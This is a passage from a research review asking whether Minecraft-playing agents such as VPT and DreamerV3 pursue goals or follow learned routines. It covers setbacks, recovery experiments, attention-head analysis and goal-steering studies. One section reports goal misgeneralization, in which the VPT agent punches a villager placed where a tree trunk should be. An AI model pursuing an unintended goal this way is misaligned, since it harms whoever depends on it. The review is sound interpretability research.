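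Prediction could still help an agent reach a goal in a new place. Dreamer 4 trains its policy inside its world model, so if the model predicted the Nether accurately, the policy could learn to act there without visiting it. This would require retraining, with researchers supplying the tasks and rewards. Hafner and colleagues didn't test the policy in the Nether or the End.

### Missing goals and missing knowledge

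An agent that fails under changed rules may have no goal, or may just not know how to reach it, and its first mistakes look the same in both cases. Its behavior after several failures is more informative, provided the screen shows that its actions are having no effect. An agent whose goal is to get wood should then try another tree, tool or material.

Total reward doesn't distinguish an agent that spends an episode trying sensible alternatives without success from one that attacks a single tree until it dies. Measuring how long the frozen DreamerV3 agent kept attacking trees that wouldn't break would be more informative than its reward of 3.0 in the Tasks world.

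Failing to find a better route is even weaker evidence. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, changed the rules of small grid worlds partway through training. DreamerV2 adapted when a different key began to open the door and when harmless lava became harmful. But when deadly lava became safe, it never discovered that it could take a shortcut across. In the first two cases, the old behavior started to fail, which gave the agent something to learn from. In the last case, the old route still worked, and the agent could find the shortcut only by stepping onto something that had always ended the game, which an agent that cared about reaching the exit would have good reason to avoid.

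In a similar lava test, Balloch compared different ways of encouraging an agent to try new things. Some agents found the shortcut and others never did, although all had the same reward. Agents with the same reward can therefore differ in how willing they are to experiment, so a test that depends on experimenting may be weak evidence of their goals.

Researchers could reduce the problem by making the change visible. Minecraft's recipe book shows each item's ingredients, so VPT could in principle detect on screen that a wooden pickaxe now needed, say, an extra log. The researchers would first have to check that VPT could follow a displayed recipe, since it may never have learned to read the book. They could then record how soon it stopped collecting the old ingredients and whether it started collecting the new ones.

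DreamerV3 crafts by command, so it can't look up a recipe. Its running memory could let it detect that a command had failed and try something else, but nothing in its training encouraged this. The rules never changed during training, so repeating an action that usually worked was a good policy. Training on many sets of rules might teach it to experiment. Mars can generate far more than seven worlds, so researchers could train one agent across hundreds of them, then test it in others without further training. An agent that did well in the new worlds might only have learned to try every tool on every block. Researchers could check this by seeing whether it stopped trying tools once it had what it needed for the next item.

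## Recovery from setbacks

An agent may also have to change its plan when the rules stay the same but something goes wrong, such as a pickaxe breaking, a tunnel running into water, or a creeper blowing up the crafting table. These setbacks avoid the main problem with altered recipes, because everything the agent learned about the game is still true.

Completing a task without interruption is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, because a fixed routine can do the same. After a setback, the usual next action no longer works, and an agent that is trying to get a diamond should find another way to get one.

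An agent can sometimes recover from a setback just by repeating a routine. If it loses its wooden pickaxe beside its crafting table, with planks and sticks left over, it is in nearly the same situation as just before it made the first one, so the same habit could produce a second. Recovery is stronger evidence of goal pursuit when the agent is in a situation that ordinary play rarely produces, such as being deep underground with iron ore but no pickaxe and no wood.

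### Kinds of setback

| Setback | Learned routine | Flexible goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tool | Keeps hitting ore it can't collect by hand, or starts again from the first log | Makes whichever tool it still needs from what it has |
| Crafting table out of reach | Carries on without one, or makes a table whenever it holds planks | Goes back or makes a new table, whichever is quicker |
| Blocked route | Keeps walking into the obstacle | Digs through, goes around or looks elsewhere |
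| Missing material | Retries the recipe, or gathers the usual amount again | Gathers only what is missing |
| Death | Starts again as in a new episode | Fetches its dropped items if it can reach them in time, and otherwise starts again |

A new crafting table takes four planks, or one log, so a player carrying wood should usually make one on the spot, while a player in a mine without wood should go back to an existing table. A policy that always went back might recover just as often, but it wouldn't be adapting its method to the situation, so going back isn't in itself a sign of goal pursuit.

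Death is a fairly weak test of recovery, because an agent that reappears near its starting point with an empty inventory is in much the same position as at the start of an episode and can repeat its opening routine. Returning for the dropped items would be stronger evidence. The items last five minutes, about 47 times as long as VPT's 6.4-second memory window, so VPT could easily have no memory of them while they were still there.

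### What success rates leave out

DreamerV3's episodes end when the agent dies, so the agent never had a chance to learn to recover from death, and the results can't show whether it would. VPT keeps playing after death, but Baker and colleagues don't report how often it died or what it did next.

Success rates also hide recovery from lesser setbacks. If q is the share of episodes with a serious setback, a is the success rate without one and r is the success rate after one, the overall success rate is

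S = (1 − q)a + qr

VPT made an iron pickaxe in about 80 percent of episodes. Suppose it always succeeds when nothing goes wrong. It could then have met setbacks in 20 percent of episodes and never recovered, or met them in 80 percent and recovered three times out of four. The second case would be much better evidence of goal pursuit, but the success rate is the same in both. Hafner and colleagues likewise report how often DreamerV3 obtained each item, without separating runs that had no setbacks from runs in which the agent recovered.

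The best evidence of recovery in VPT is that the reward-trained agent sometimes went back to its crafting tables, even though its reward encouraged it to leave them behind. But it may have learned to do this from the human players in its training videos. Those players must also have replaced worn-out tools and returned to where they died, so behavioral cloning trained the policy on many kinds of recovery.

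A useful experiment would test whether VPT returns to crafting tables that have been out of sight for longer than its memory window. Results from DreamerV3 would be easier to interpret because it was not trained on human play.

### A hundred attempts at one crafting step

More detailed records of failure come from agents that plan with language models. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, describe a system in which GPT-4o chooses subgoals such as "craft one iron pickaxe". STEVE-1 does the walking and mining, helper programs operate the crafting and smelting menus, and a checker looks at the inventory before it counts a subgoal as done. The system completed 76 percent of tasks, which ranged from wooden tools to redstone devices, the game's simple machinery. The researchers put all its failures down to five causes:

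| What happened | Cause | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 attempts at one crafting step | The crafting helper moved the cursor without looking at the menu, so its clicks missed the cells | Controller |
| The agent left its crafting table and couldn't reach it again | STEVE-1 wandered off, and a disabled check let this pass unnoticed | Controller |
| Thousands of steps of exploring with nothing gained | STEVE-1 has about six seconds of memory, and its instruction loses influence over time | Controller |
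| The plan stopped at a wooden or stone item when the target needed iron | GPT-4o copied an example from an easier task | Planner |
| The plan asked for 11 pieces of cobblestone when the agent already had 10 | The stored plan used worst-case quantities instead of the recipe's minimum | Planner |

The repeated crafting attempts were the most common failure on tasks that needed iron or anything later in the chain. The planner had chosen the right subgoal, and the agent had completed every earlier one, but it kept pursuing this one without trying a different method. A person would have looked at the menu to see where the items were going. The retry loop was part of the hand-written software, so it provides little evidence about what training produces.

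Changing the example given to GPT-4o reduced the planning errors, which better mouse control could not have done. When the example was a stone-tool task, the system completed none of the 17 iron tasks because its plans stopped too soon. When the example included the full recipe chain, the system completed 11.

Researchers can separate planning errors from control errors by supplying the right subgoal by hand. If the failure disappears, the planner caused it. If it persists, they can test the controller on that step alone. VPT and DreamerV3 don't output explicit subgoals, so only the second check works for them.

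Wu, Zhu and colleagues also compare two attempts at making a wooden pickaxe. An earlier system, Optimus-1, didn't account for the planks used to make the crafting table, so it ran short at the last step. It then revised its plan, mined the one extra log it needed, made four planks and finished the pickaxe. StructAgent had a correct plan from the start and finished in 2,431 steps without revising it, so only Optimus-1's run shows an agent recovering from a setback.

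### Learning remedies from failure

*MineEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that stores remedies for its failures. A language model plans, STEVE-1 carries out the subgoals, and neither network changes during practice. After each subgoal, the software records whether it succeeded, what changed in the inventory, what kind of failure occurred and how much progress the agent made. It calculates progress as

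p = λ₁M/(ε₁ + M) + λ₂C/(ε₂ + C) + λ₃G

where M is how much the agent's position varied, C is how much its inventory changed, and G is progress specific to the task, such as smelting. The λs are weights, and the εs control how quickly the first two terms level off. If p is below a threshold and the subgoal is unfinished, the software treats the agent as stuck. Repeated failures also trigger a remedy, which helps because an agent running around aimlessly could score well on M.

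A remedy specifies when it applies and what to do. In one example, the agent kept moving along the edge of high ground without reaching its target tree, and the remedy was to break the dirt in the way or take another route. In another, the agent tried to make a tool in the small inventory grid, and the remedy was to make and place a crafting table first. The planner keeps the completed part of its plan and rewrites only the rest.

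The experiment varied the information available for writing remedies while keeping the planner, the controller and the number of language-model calls the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed. The last column gives the average over 42 tasks that involve iron, redstone, diamond or armor.

| Information about each attempt | Iron tasks | Diamond tasks | All hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
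| Success or failure only | 42.4 | 10.3 | 27.1 |
| A written reflection on the whole attempt | 46.9 | 11.9 | 30.0 |
| Detailed record of each subgoal | 55.8 | 17.1 | 37.1 |

The agent also kept successful procedures, which the researchers call skills. It did better in all four groups of hard tasks with only remedies than with only skills. In a separate test, they froze the store of remedies and skills after different amounts of practice. Success on hard tasks rose from 25.1 percent with an empty store to 35.0 percent after 400 episodes, when it held 191 remedies and 143 skills. An agent that wrote free-form reflections instead reached 29.6 percent.

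Some of this knowledge carried over to harder targets. In another experiment, the agent completed 2.9 percent of diamond tasks with nothing stored, 13.9 percent after practicing only on diamond tasks, and 16.4 percent after practicing only on easier ones. Many setbacks, such as a missing crafting table, are the same whatever the target.

These figures show that knowing what went wrong helps, but they measure completed tasks, not recoveries. Some of the improvement probably comes from avoiding failures, because the planner receives relevant remedies before it starts. A stored remedy can also make recovery routine. An agent has to change its plan the first time it discovers that it lacks a crafting table, but after that it can apply the same fix whenever the problem recurs. As with XENON, the researchers designed the procedure for learning from failure, so its success provides little evidence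 about whether VPT or DreamerV3 would adapt the same way.

### Studies that measure recovery directly

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) introduces a survival game for language-model agents and scores several kinds of recovery, such as finding food after starving, winning a fight after an earlier defeat, and fetching the missing ingredients after a failed attempt at crafting. For each kind, the scoring separates agents that recovered, agents that met the setback but didn't recover, and agents that never met it, a distinction that an overall success rate doesn't show.

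An agent can succeed on a second attempt without playing any better if the effects of its first attempt persist. In Lin and colleagues' game, an enemy can remain wounded after knocking out the player's character, so an agent may eventually win by repeating the same tactics. They therefore distinguish this from completing a fresh expedition and getting out alive. A Minecraft agent can benefit in the same way if a tunnel it dug before dying is still there when it returns.

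*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, found that they rarely attempted to recover unless something explicitly directed them to. Explicit recovery did better by an average of 17.86 percent across Linux and Windows. General-purpose models also had more potential to recover than models with further training for computer use. This resembles the overtrained mice that became less flexible, although the two kinds of model may differ in other ways. With recovery added, the overall success rate of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose only from 70.3 to 71.8 percent, which illustrates that an overall rate can be a poor measure of recovery.

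*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested whether agents do better after restarting a puzzle they have made unsolvable. In 72 retries from restarted boards, some agents had no record of the failed attempt, some had the full history and others had their own summary of it. Such aids changed the behavior they targeted far more than how often agents solved the puzzle. An agent can therefore recognize that it needs to restart and still repeat the plan that failed.

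### Removing a pickaxe

A better test of the trained Minecraft policies would be to take away a pickaxe at a random moment. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Let the agent play until it has a stone pickaxe, then choose a random moment over the next few minutes. Save the game and the policy's memory.
2. Continue from the save with the pickaxe missing. In a comparison run, remove something useless, such as a few blocks of dirt, in case any sudden change to the inventory disrupts the policy.
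3. Record how long the agent takes to get another pickaxe and what it collects on the way. Count runs that end without a replacement as failures, since leaving them out would make the agent look quicker.
4. Repeat each version many times, because the policy picks its actions partly at random.

The time an agent takes to replace a stone pickaxe can be compared with the time it took to make its first one. An agent that still has a wooden pickaxe, two sticks and a crafting table needs only three pieces of cobblestone, so it should be much faster the second time. If it goes back to chopping trees and takes about as long as before, it is probably repeating its opening routine.

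However, a slow replacement doesn't always mean that the agent is following a routine. An agent at the bottom of a mine without wood may need longer than it did the first time, when there were trees nearby. Researchers could allow for this by having people play on from the same saves, and then check whether the agent's replacement time depends on what it is missing. An agent pursuing a goal should be quicker when it already has more of the materials, while one that always starts again from a log should take about as long whatever it is carrying.

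VPT's and DreamerV3's reward functions give a reward only for the first stone pickaxe in an episode, so replacing it is useful only as a means to other rewards. But VPT's input doesn't include which rewards it has already received, so it may make a second pickaxe through the same learned behavior that produced the first.

DreamerV3 receives its current inventory and a record of the highest count it has reached for each item. If researchers removed its stone pickaxe, the inventory would show none, but the record would still show one. If the policy uses that record to decide which stage comes next, the agent may go looking for iron ore that it can no longer mine. Researchers could test this by also erasing the pickaxe from the record in half of the runs. An agent that made a replacement only in those runs would be following the record instead of responding to its need for a tool.

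The experiment should also include cases where a replacement would be useless. An agent that already has a stone pickaxe doesn't need to replace a wooden one. For VPT, a more revealing test would take away the iron pickaxe when the agent has three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table within reach. The agent could immediately make a diamond pickaxe, which does everything an iron one does. If it went looking for more iron instead, it would be following a routine or treating the iron pickaxe as valuable in itself.

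Such cases are uncommon, because VPT finds a diamond in slightly under a fifth of its episodes. Collecting 100 of them would take well over 500 episodes, still far fewer than the 1.4 million it played in training. Removing the pickaxe just before the time limit would be easier to arrange but less fair, because VPT can't see how much time is left. A replacement would be useless then too, but even a good planner without that information would have reason to make one.

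## Staged situations and the network's inner workings

Researchers can also stage unusual situations for an agent or examine its network while it plays. Jucys and colleagues did both with VPT's reward-trained agent. They started from a puzzle about its memory window, which covers only 6.4 seconds even though the agent takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds. They compare the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician who could still play long piano pieces after amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory.

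### Keeping its place in the task

Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent uses its memory as well as the items shown on the current screen, because it also copes when its items are in different slots, including slots that are visible only when the inventory is open. When they reset the memory at every step, the agent barely reached a tree, slowly chopped one log and never crafted anything.

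This shows that the agent needs memory to act, but not that it uses memory to track which stage it has reached. It may need the last few frames just to move a cursor across a menu. Memory is normally empty only at the start of an episode, so the resets may also have made every frame resemble an opening frame.

To see which past frames the agent uses, the researchers examined its attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different frames. VPT has four layers of 16 heads. Each head gives every frame i in the window a weight. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight is

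wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

where q is a list of numbers computed from the current frame and kᵢ is one computed from frame i. The better the two match, the larger the weight. The head then outputs Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information it takes from frame i.

Over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, the attention heads collectively always gave a lot of weight to the last three or four frames. They also repeatedly attended to certain earlier frames, which Jucys and colleagues call key-frames, such as those in which a block of dirt or cobblestone broke or the message for making a stone pickaxe appeared. The researchers suggest that the agent uses the recent frames to keep track of its current action and the key-frames to identify which part of the task it has reached.

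The researchers rightly call this reading speculative. A large attention weight shows that a head draws on a frame, but not what the network does with the information. They didn't test whether deleting the key-frames made the agent lose track of where it was.

Key-frames can't explain everything, because the message about the stone pickaxe leaves the window within seconds, while the search for iron can take minutes. Little information seems to last beyond the window. When the researchers inserted a single image of the inventory screen at step 50, it still affected the action probabilities after leaving the window, but only by about 0.1 percent. The agent probably has to work out its place in the task again from the screen every few seconds. A learned routine would work this way, but so could an agent that repeatedly checked what it still needed for a pickaxe.

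### What single heads and outputs do

Some heads respond to recognizable events. Their labels give the layer number and then the head number, both counted from zero.

| Head | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Gives weight to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open |
| 0.9 | Gives weight to the previous frame, except while the inventory is opening or closing |
| 1.2 | Gives weight mostly to every fourth frame |
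| 2.2 | Gives weight to the current frame when the agent looks up |
| 3.3 | Produces a distinct output when the agent needs the crafting table's menu |

Head 3.3 comes closest to representing a subgoal. Its pattern begins just after the agent finishes the previous stage and lasts while the agent selects the crafting table, jumps, places the table underneath itself and opens it. The same pattern appears at several points in the crafting chain. But the agent performs much the same actions each time, so the pattern might represent the need for a table or just the routine for placing one.

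To find out which outputs affect behavior, the researchers recorded 15 seconds of play and set the heads' individual outputs to zero, one at a time. With 128 outputs per head, this took 8,192 tests per frame. Disabling an output made a meaningful difference only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, not when the probability of attacking was close to 0 or 100 percent. In the first layer, the most influential outputs belonged to head 0.9. Earlier researchers had disabled that entire head and found that the agent completed its tasks as well as before.

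The network evidently has enough redundancy that no single output controls a confident action. These tests can't distinguish a goal spread over many outputs from a habit, because both would survive them. Jucys and colleagues suggest disabling the connections between heads instead, a method that has helped researchers trace how language models work.

### A tree, a diamond and four logs

In one staged situation, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was far more rewarding. The agent chose the tree in the first trial and the diamond in the second.

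Two trials are far too few to estimate how often the agent would choose the diamond, since one success in two is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 99 percent. The choice also does little to show whether the agent is pursuing a goal or following a routine. An agent that wanted a diamond pickaxe would also need wood from the tree, and neither the tree nor the ore would disappear, so it could collect them in either order. Giving the agent sticks and a crafting table at the start would make the test fairer, because it could then make the pickaxe without more wood.

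In another situation, the agent started with four logs, more than enough for a crafting table. In most episodes, it crafted with the logs and carried on with the task. On the first try, however, it ran around for a while, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the cursor, dropped them and went to look for trees, as if its routine had to begin with chopping. The researchers hadn't recorded that try, and it took more than 500 further episodes before the agent did it again.

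The usual result is evidence that the agent isn't following a fixed script that always starts at the first tree. It is consistent with an agent that treats wood as a means to a table, but also with a habit of crafting whenever there are logs in the inventory. Counting the logs the agent chopped afterward would help distinguish these two explanations.

The first try was misleading because the policy samples its actions. When the agent faces a tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99 percent, so it behaves almost identically every time. In less clear-cut situations, the same starting point can lead to very different episodes. In about 100 runs, the researchers placed two villagers equally far away on the agent's left and right. It went to each side about half the time. In several runs it ignored both villagers and ran to trees farther off, and in one it turned around and left.

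Detecting even a fairly large change in behavior therefore takes many episodes. If an intervention raises the rate of some action from 30 to 40 percent, a researcher would need about 350 episodes with the intervention and 350 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 15 minutes of processor time per episode, the experiment would take about 175 hours. Jucys and colleagues instead mostly measured changes in action probabilities on recorded frames. These measurements give the same result every time and take much less processor time, but they show only what the agent might do at the next step, not where it would end up.

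### The villager under the leaves

The best-known result came from an attempt to fool the agent's vision. Villagers are computer-controlled characters, and some wear brown. Jucys and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under tree leaves, but stopped when the villagers ran away. So they replaced a tree's trunk with a villager, left leaves and logs above it, and held the villager in place with invisible blocks. The agent punched the villager to death in about 30 percent of episodes, which took around 20 punches.

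The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, or competent pursuit of an unintended goal, but they also say that the agent mistook the villager for a tree, which is a different explanation. An agent that mistakes a villager for a trunk may have the goal it was trained for, which is to get wood. It isn't pursuing that goal competently, since villagers don't drop logs when punched. The agent may also have no goal at all, if seeing brown below green simply triggers an attack.

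Several details suggest that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. An agent that wanted to kill villagers should have chased the ones that ran, but this one did not. In one episode, it attacked the villager and then opened its empty inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree. In the 15-second recording, it punched the villager for about three seconds, roughly the time it takes to chop a log, and then looked up and attacked the real logs. It may have looked up because it wanted wood and noticed that no log had appeared, or because it always looks up after the usual amount of chopping.

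The confusion wasn't complete, however. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack to which the policy gave a probability below 99 percent. The agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, then got stuck trying to dig through grass. In that trial at least, the policy must have given attacking the villager a lower probability than attacking the tree.

Researchers could test the explanations by changing the villager's clothes or removing the leaves. If the agent then stopped attacking, its response would have to depend on the resemblance to a tree. They could also look for a signal in the network that distinguishes trees from everything else. If the villager produced that signal too, the mistake would be in perception. If the network's activity clearly differed between villagers and trees and the agent attacked anyway, a wrong goal or a simple trigger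 would be more likely.

The boundary is hard to draw for other agents too. The CoinRun researchers acknowledge in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the problem can resemble an image classifier's reliance on unreliable features. They had also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and later found that it followed color more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced this apparent preference to the color channel (red, green or blue) that the agent had learned to use to detect its target. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could reverse the preference. The paper draws on more than 1,000 trained agents, so its evidence is much stronger than a single agent could provide.

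Jucys and colleagues admit the same weakness in their own work, comparing themselves to a laboratory "with a single rat". *MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) compares 140 versions of VPT, all trained to follow instructions with the same settings but different randomness. The agents were similarly capable at familiar tasks, but in one test with villagers, one agent killed them less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent. Even training runs that differed only by the smallest possible change to one initial weight produced agents whose behavior varied nearly as much as that of agents trained with entirely different randomness. Several attention heads kept their known roles, but the agents varied considerably in how much attention they gave the same important frame.

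The 30 percent figure therefore describes one trained network and is little evidence of what VPT's training method generally produces. Agents that look nearly the same in ordinary play may behave very differently in a staged situation.

### Finding a target and changing it

Stronger evidence of an internal goal would come from finding something in the network that identifies what the agent is pursuing, then changing it and seeing the agent competently pursue something else. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). A successful probe isn't enough, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the later layers may never use what the probe decodes.

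*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is a simple example of both staging situations and examining a network's inner workings. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. When they raised one activation out of 32,768, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze that corresponded to that activation.

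The edits gave only partial control of the agent. Some places were hard to send it to, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. As with the villager, the edit may have changed the agent's goal or only where it detected cheese. In either case, the network contained a target that guided many different routes, which is more than a reflex to turn left or right.

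### Plans in Sokoban and chess

Researchers have found plans as well as targets inside networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network learned by reinforcement learning without a separate world model. Probes of the network predicted which way the agent would later push a box off each square far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

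They then changed the plans in levels that had a short solution and a long one. If g is the list of activations for a square and w is the direction a probe uses to recognize some future move there, the edit is

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the direction for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction for the move that leads into it. When made in the network's last layer, these edits caused the agent to walk the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Edits of the same size in random directions did so in 27.8 and 4.1 percent. The agent still solved the puzzle, so the edits changed its route without impairing its ability to play.

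Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the method a similar network uses. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another path can replace them. Wiping the channels that store these paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the remaining channels.

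These results show that reinforcement learning can produce real planning in a network that nobody designed to plan, which counts against the view that it produces only habits. But planning is more useful in Sokoban than in Minecraft, because the whole board is visible and one bad push can make a level impossible. The network also runs several rounds of computation before each move. Because its goal never changes, the experiments did not find a goal that researchers can replace, although they did find plans that researchers can alter.

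A plan inside a network doesn't always decide what the network does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the chess program Leela represents its own later moves when choosing the next one, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) traced this look-ahead as far as the seventh move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found thousands of puzzles where Leela's middle layers had the right move but its final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favored safer moves. Steering the network away from that preference recovered the right move in 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

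A Minecraft agent could likewise represent a diamond as its target and still chop the nearest tree because an old habit overrides that goal. Staged situations alone would not reveal the goal. The chess result is also limited as evidence about goals arising from training, because Leela learned by predicting the choices of a search program that explicitly examines future moves.

### The closest test to Minecraft

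The most relevant experiment used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which agents gather materials, craft tools and fight. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for goals inside a network of about 5 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. The researcher trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with.

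The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's description of the surroundings and inventory. An agent with wood beside a crafting table will probably make a tool, and we can predict that without looking inside the network. Adding the probes' directions to the activations, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, didn't make the agent pursue other items.

Changing the network's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows or only for making torches, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. Transferring weights for two goals at once usually made it pursue both.

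The researcher interprets the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes", each tied to a goal it met in training, and no general planner that can take on a new target. The transplanted weights may only have strengthened the habits that lead to torches or cows. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can follow a crafting chain without an explicit internal goal, but it comes from one small network, and the probes could detect only information stored in a simple form. A better test would use moments when the surroundings don't reveal the next item. If a probe could still predict that item, the network would have to be storing information about what it is working toward.

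### What this would take in VPT

Jucys and colleagues also steered VPT. They recorded activations from one layer while the agent faced a tree, subtracted the activations recorded in an empty field, and added three times the difference during play. The agent kept punching the air even with no trees around, and could no longer complete its usual tasks. When they reversed the sign, the agent did not punch a tree directly in front of it.

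The activations clearly affect behavior, but they seem to control attacking more than the pursuit of wood. An agent whose goal had changed to wood should have gone to find a tree. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a scoring method that would help here. After an attempt to redirect a language model, a judge records whether the model pursues the new subgoal, the old one, a mixture or neither. Under this method, an agent that punched the air would be scored as pursuing neither goal.

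Head 3.3 would be a good place to try again. Researchers could copy its output from a moment when the agent needs a crafting table into moments when it doesn't, some where it is carrying a table and others where it has no wood. If the output only triggers the placing routine, the agent should place a table if it has one, and otherwise jump or press keys to no effect. If the output represents a table as a subgoal, the agent without wood should go chop a tree.
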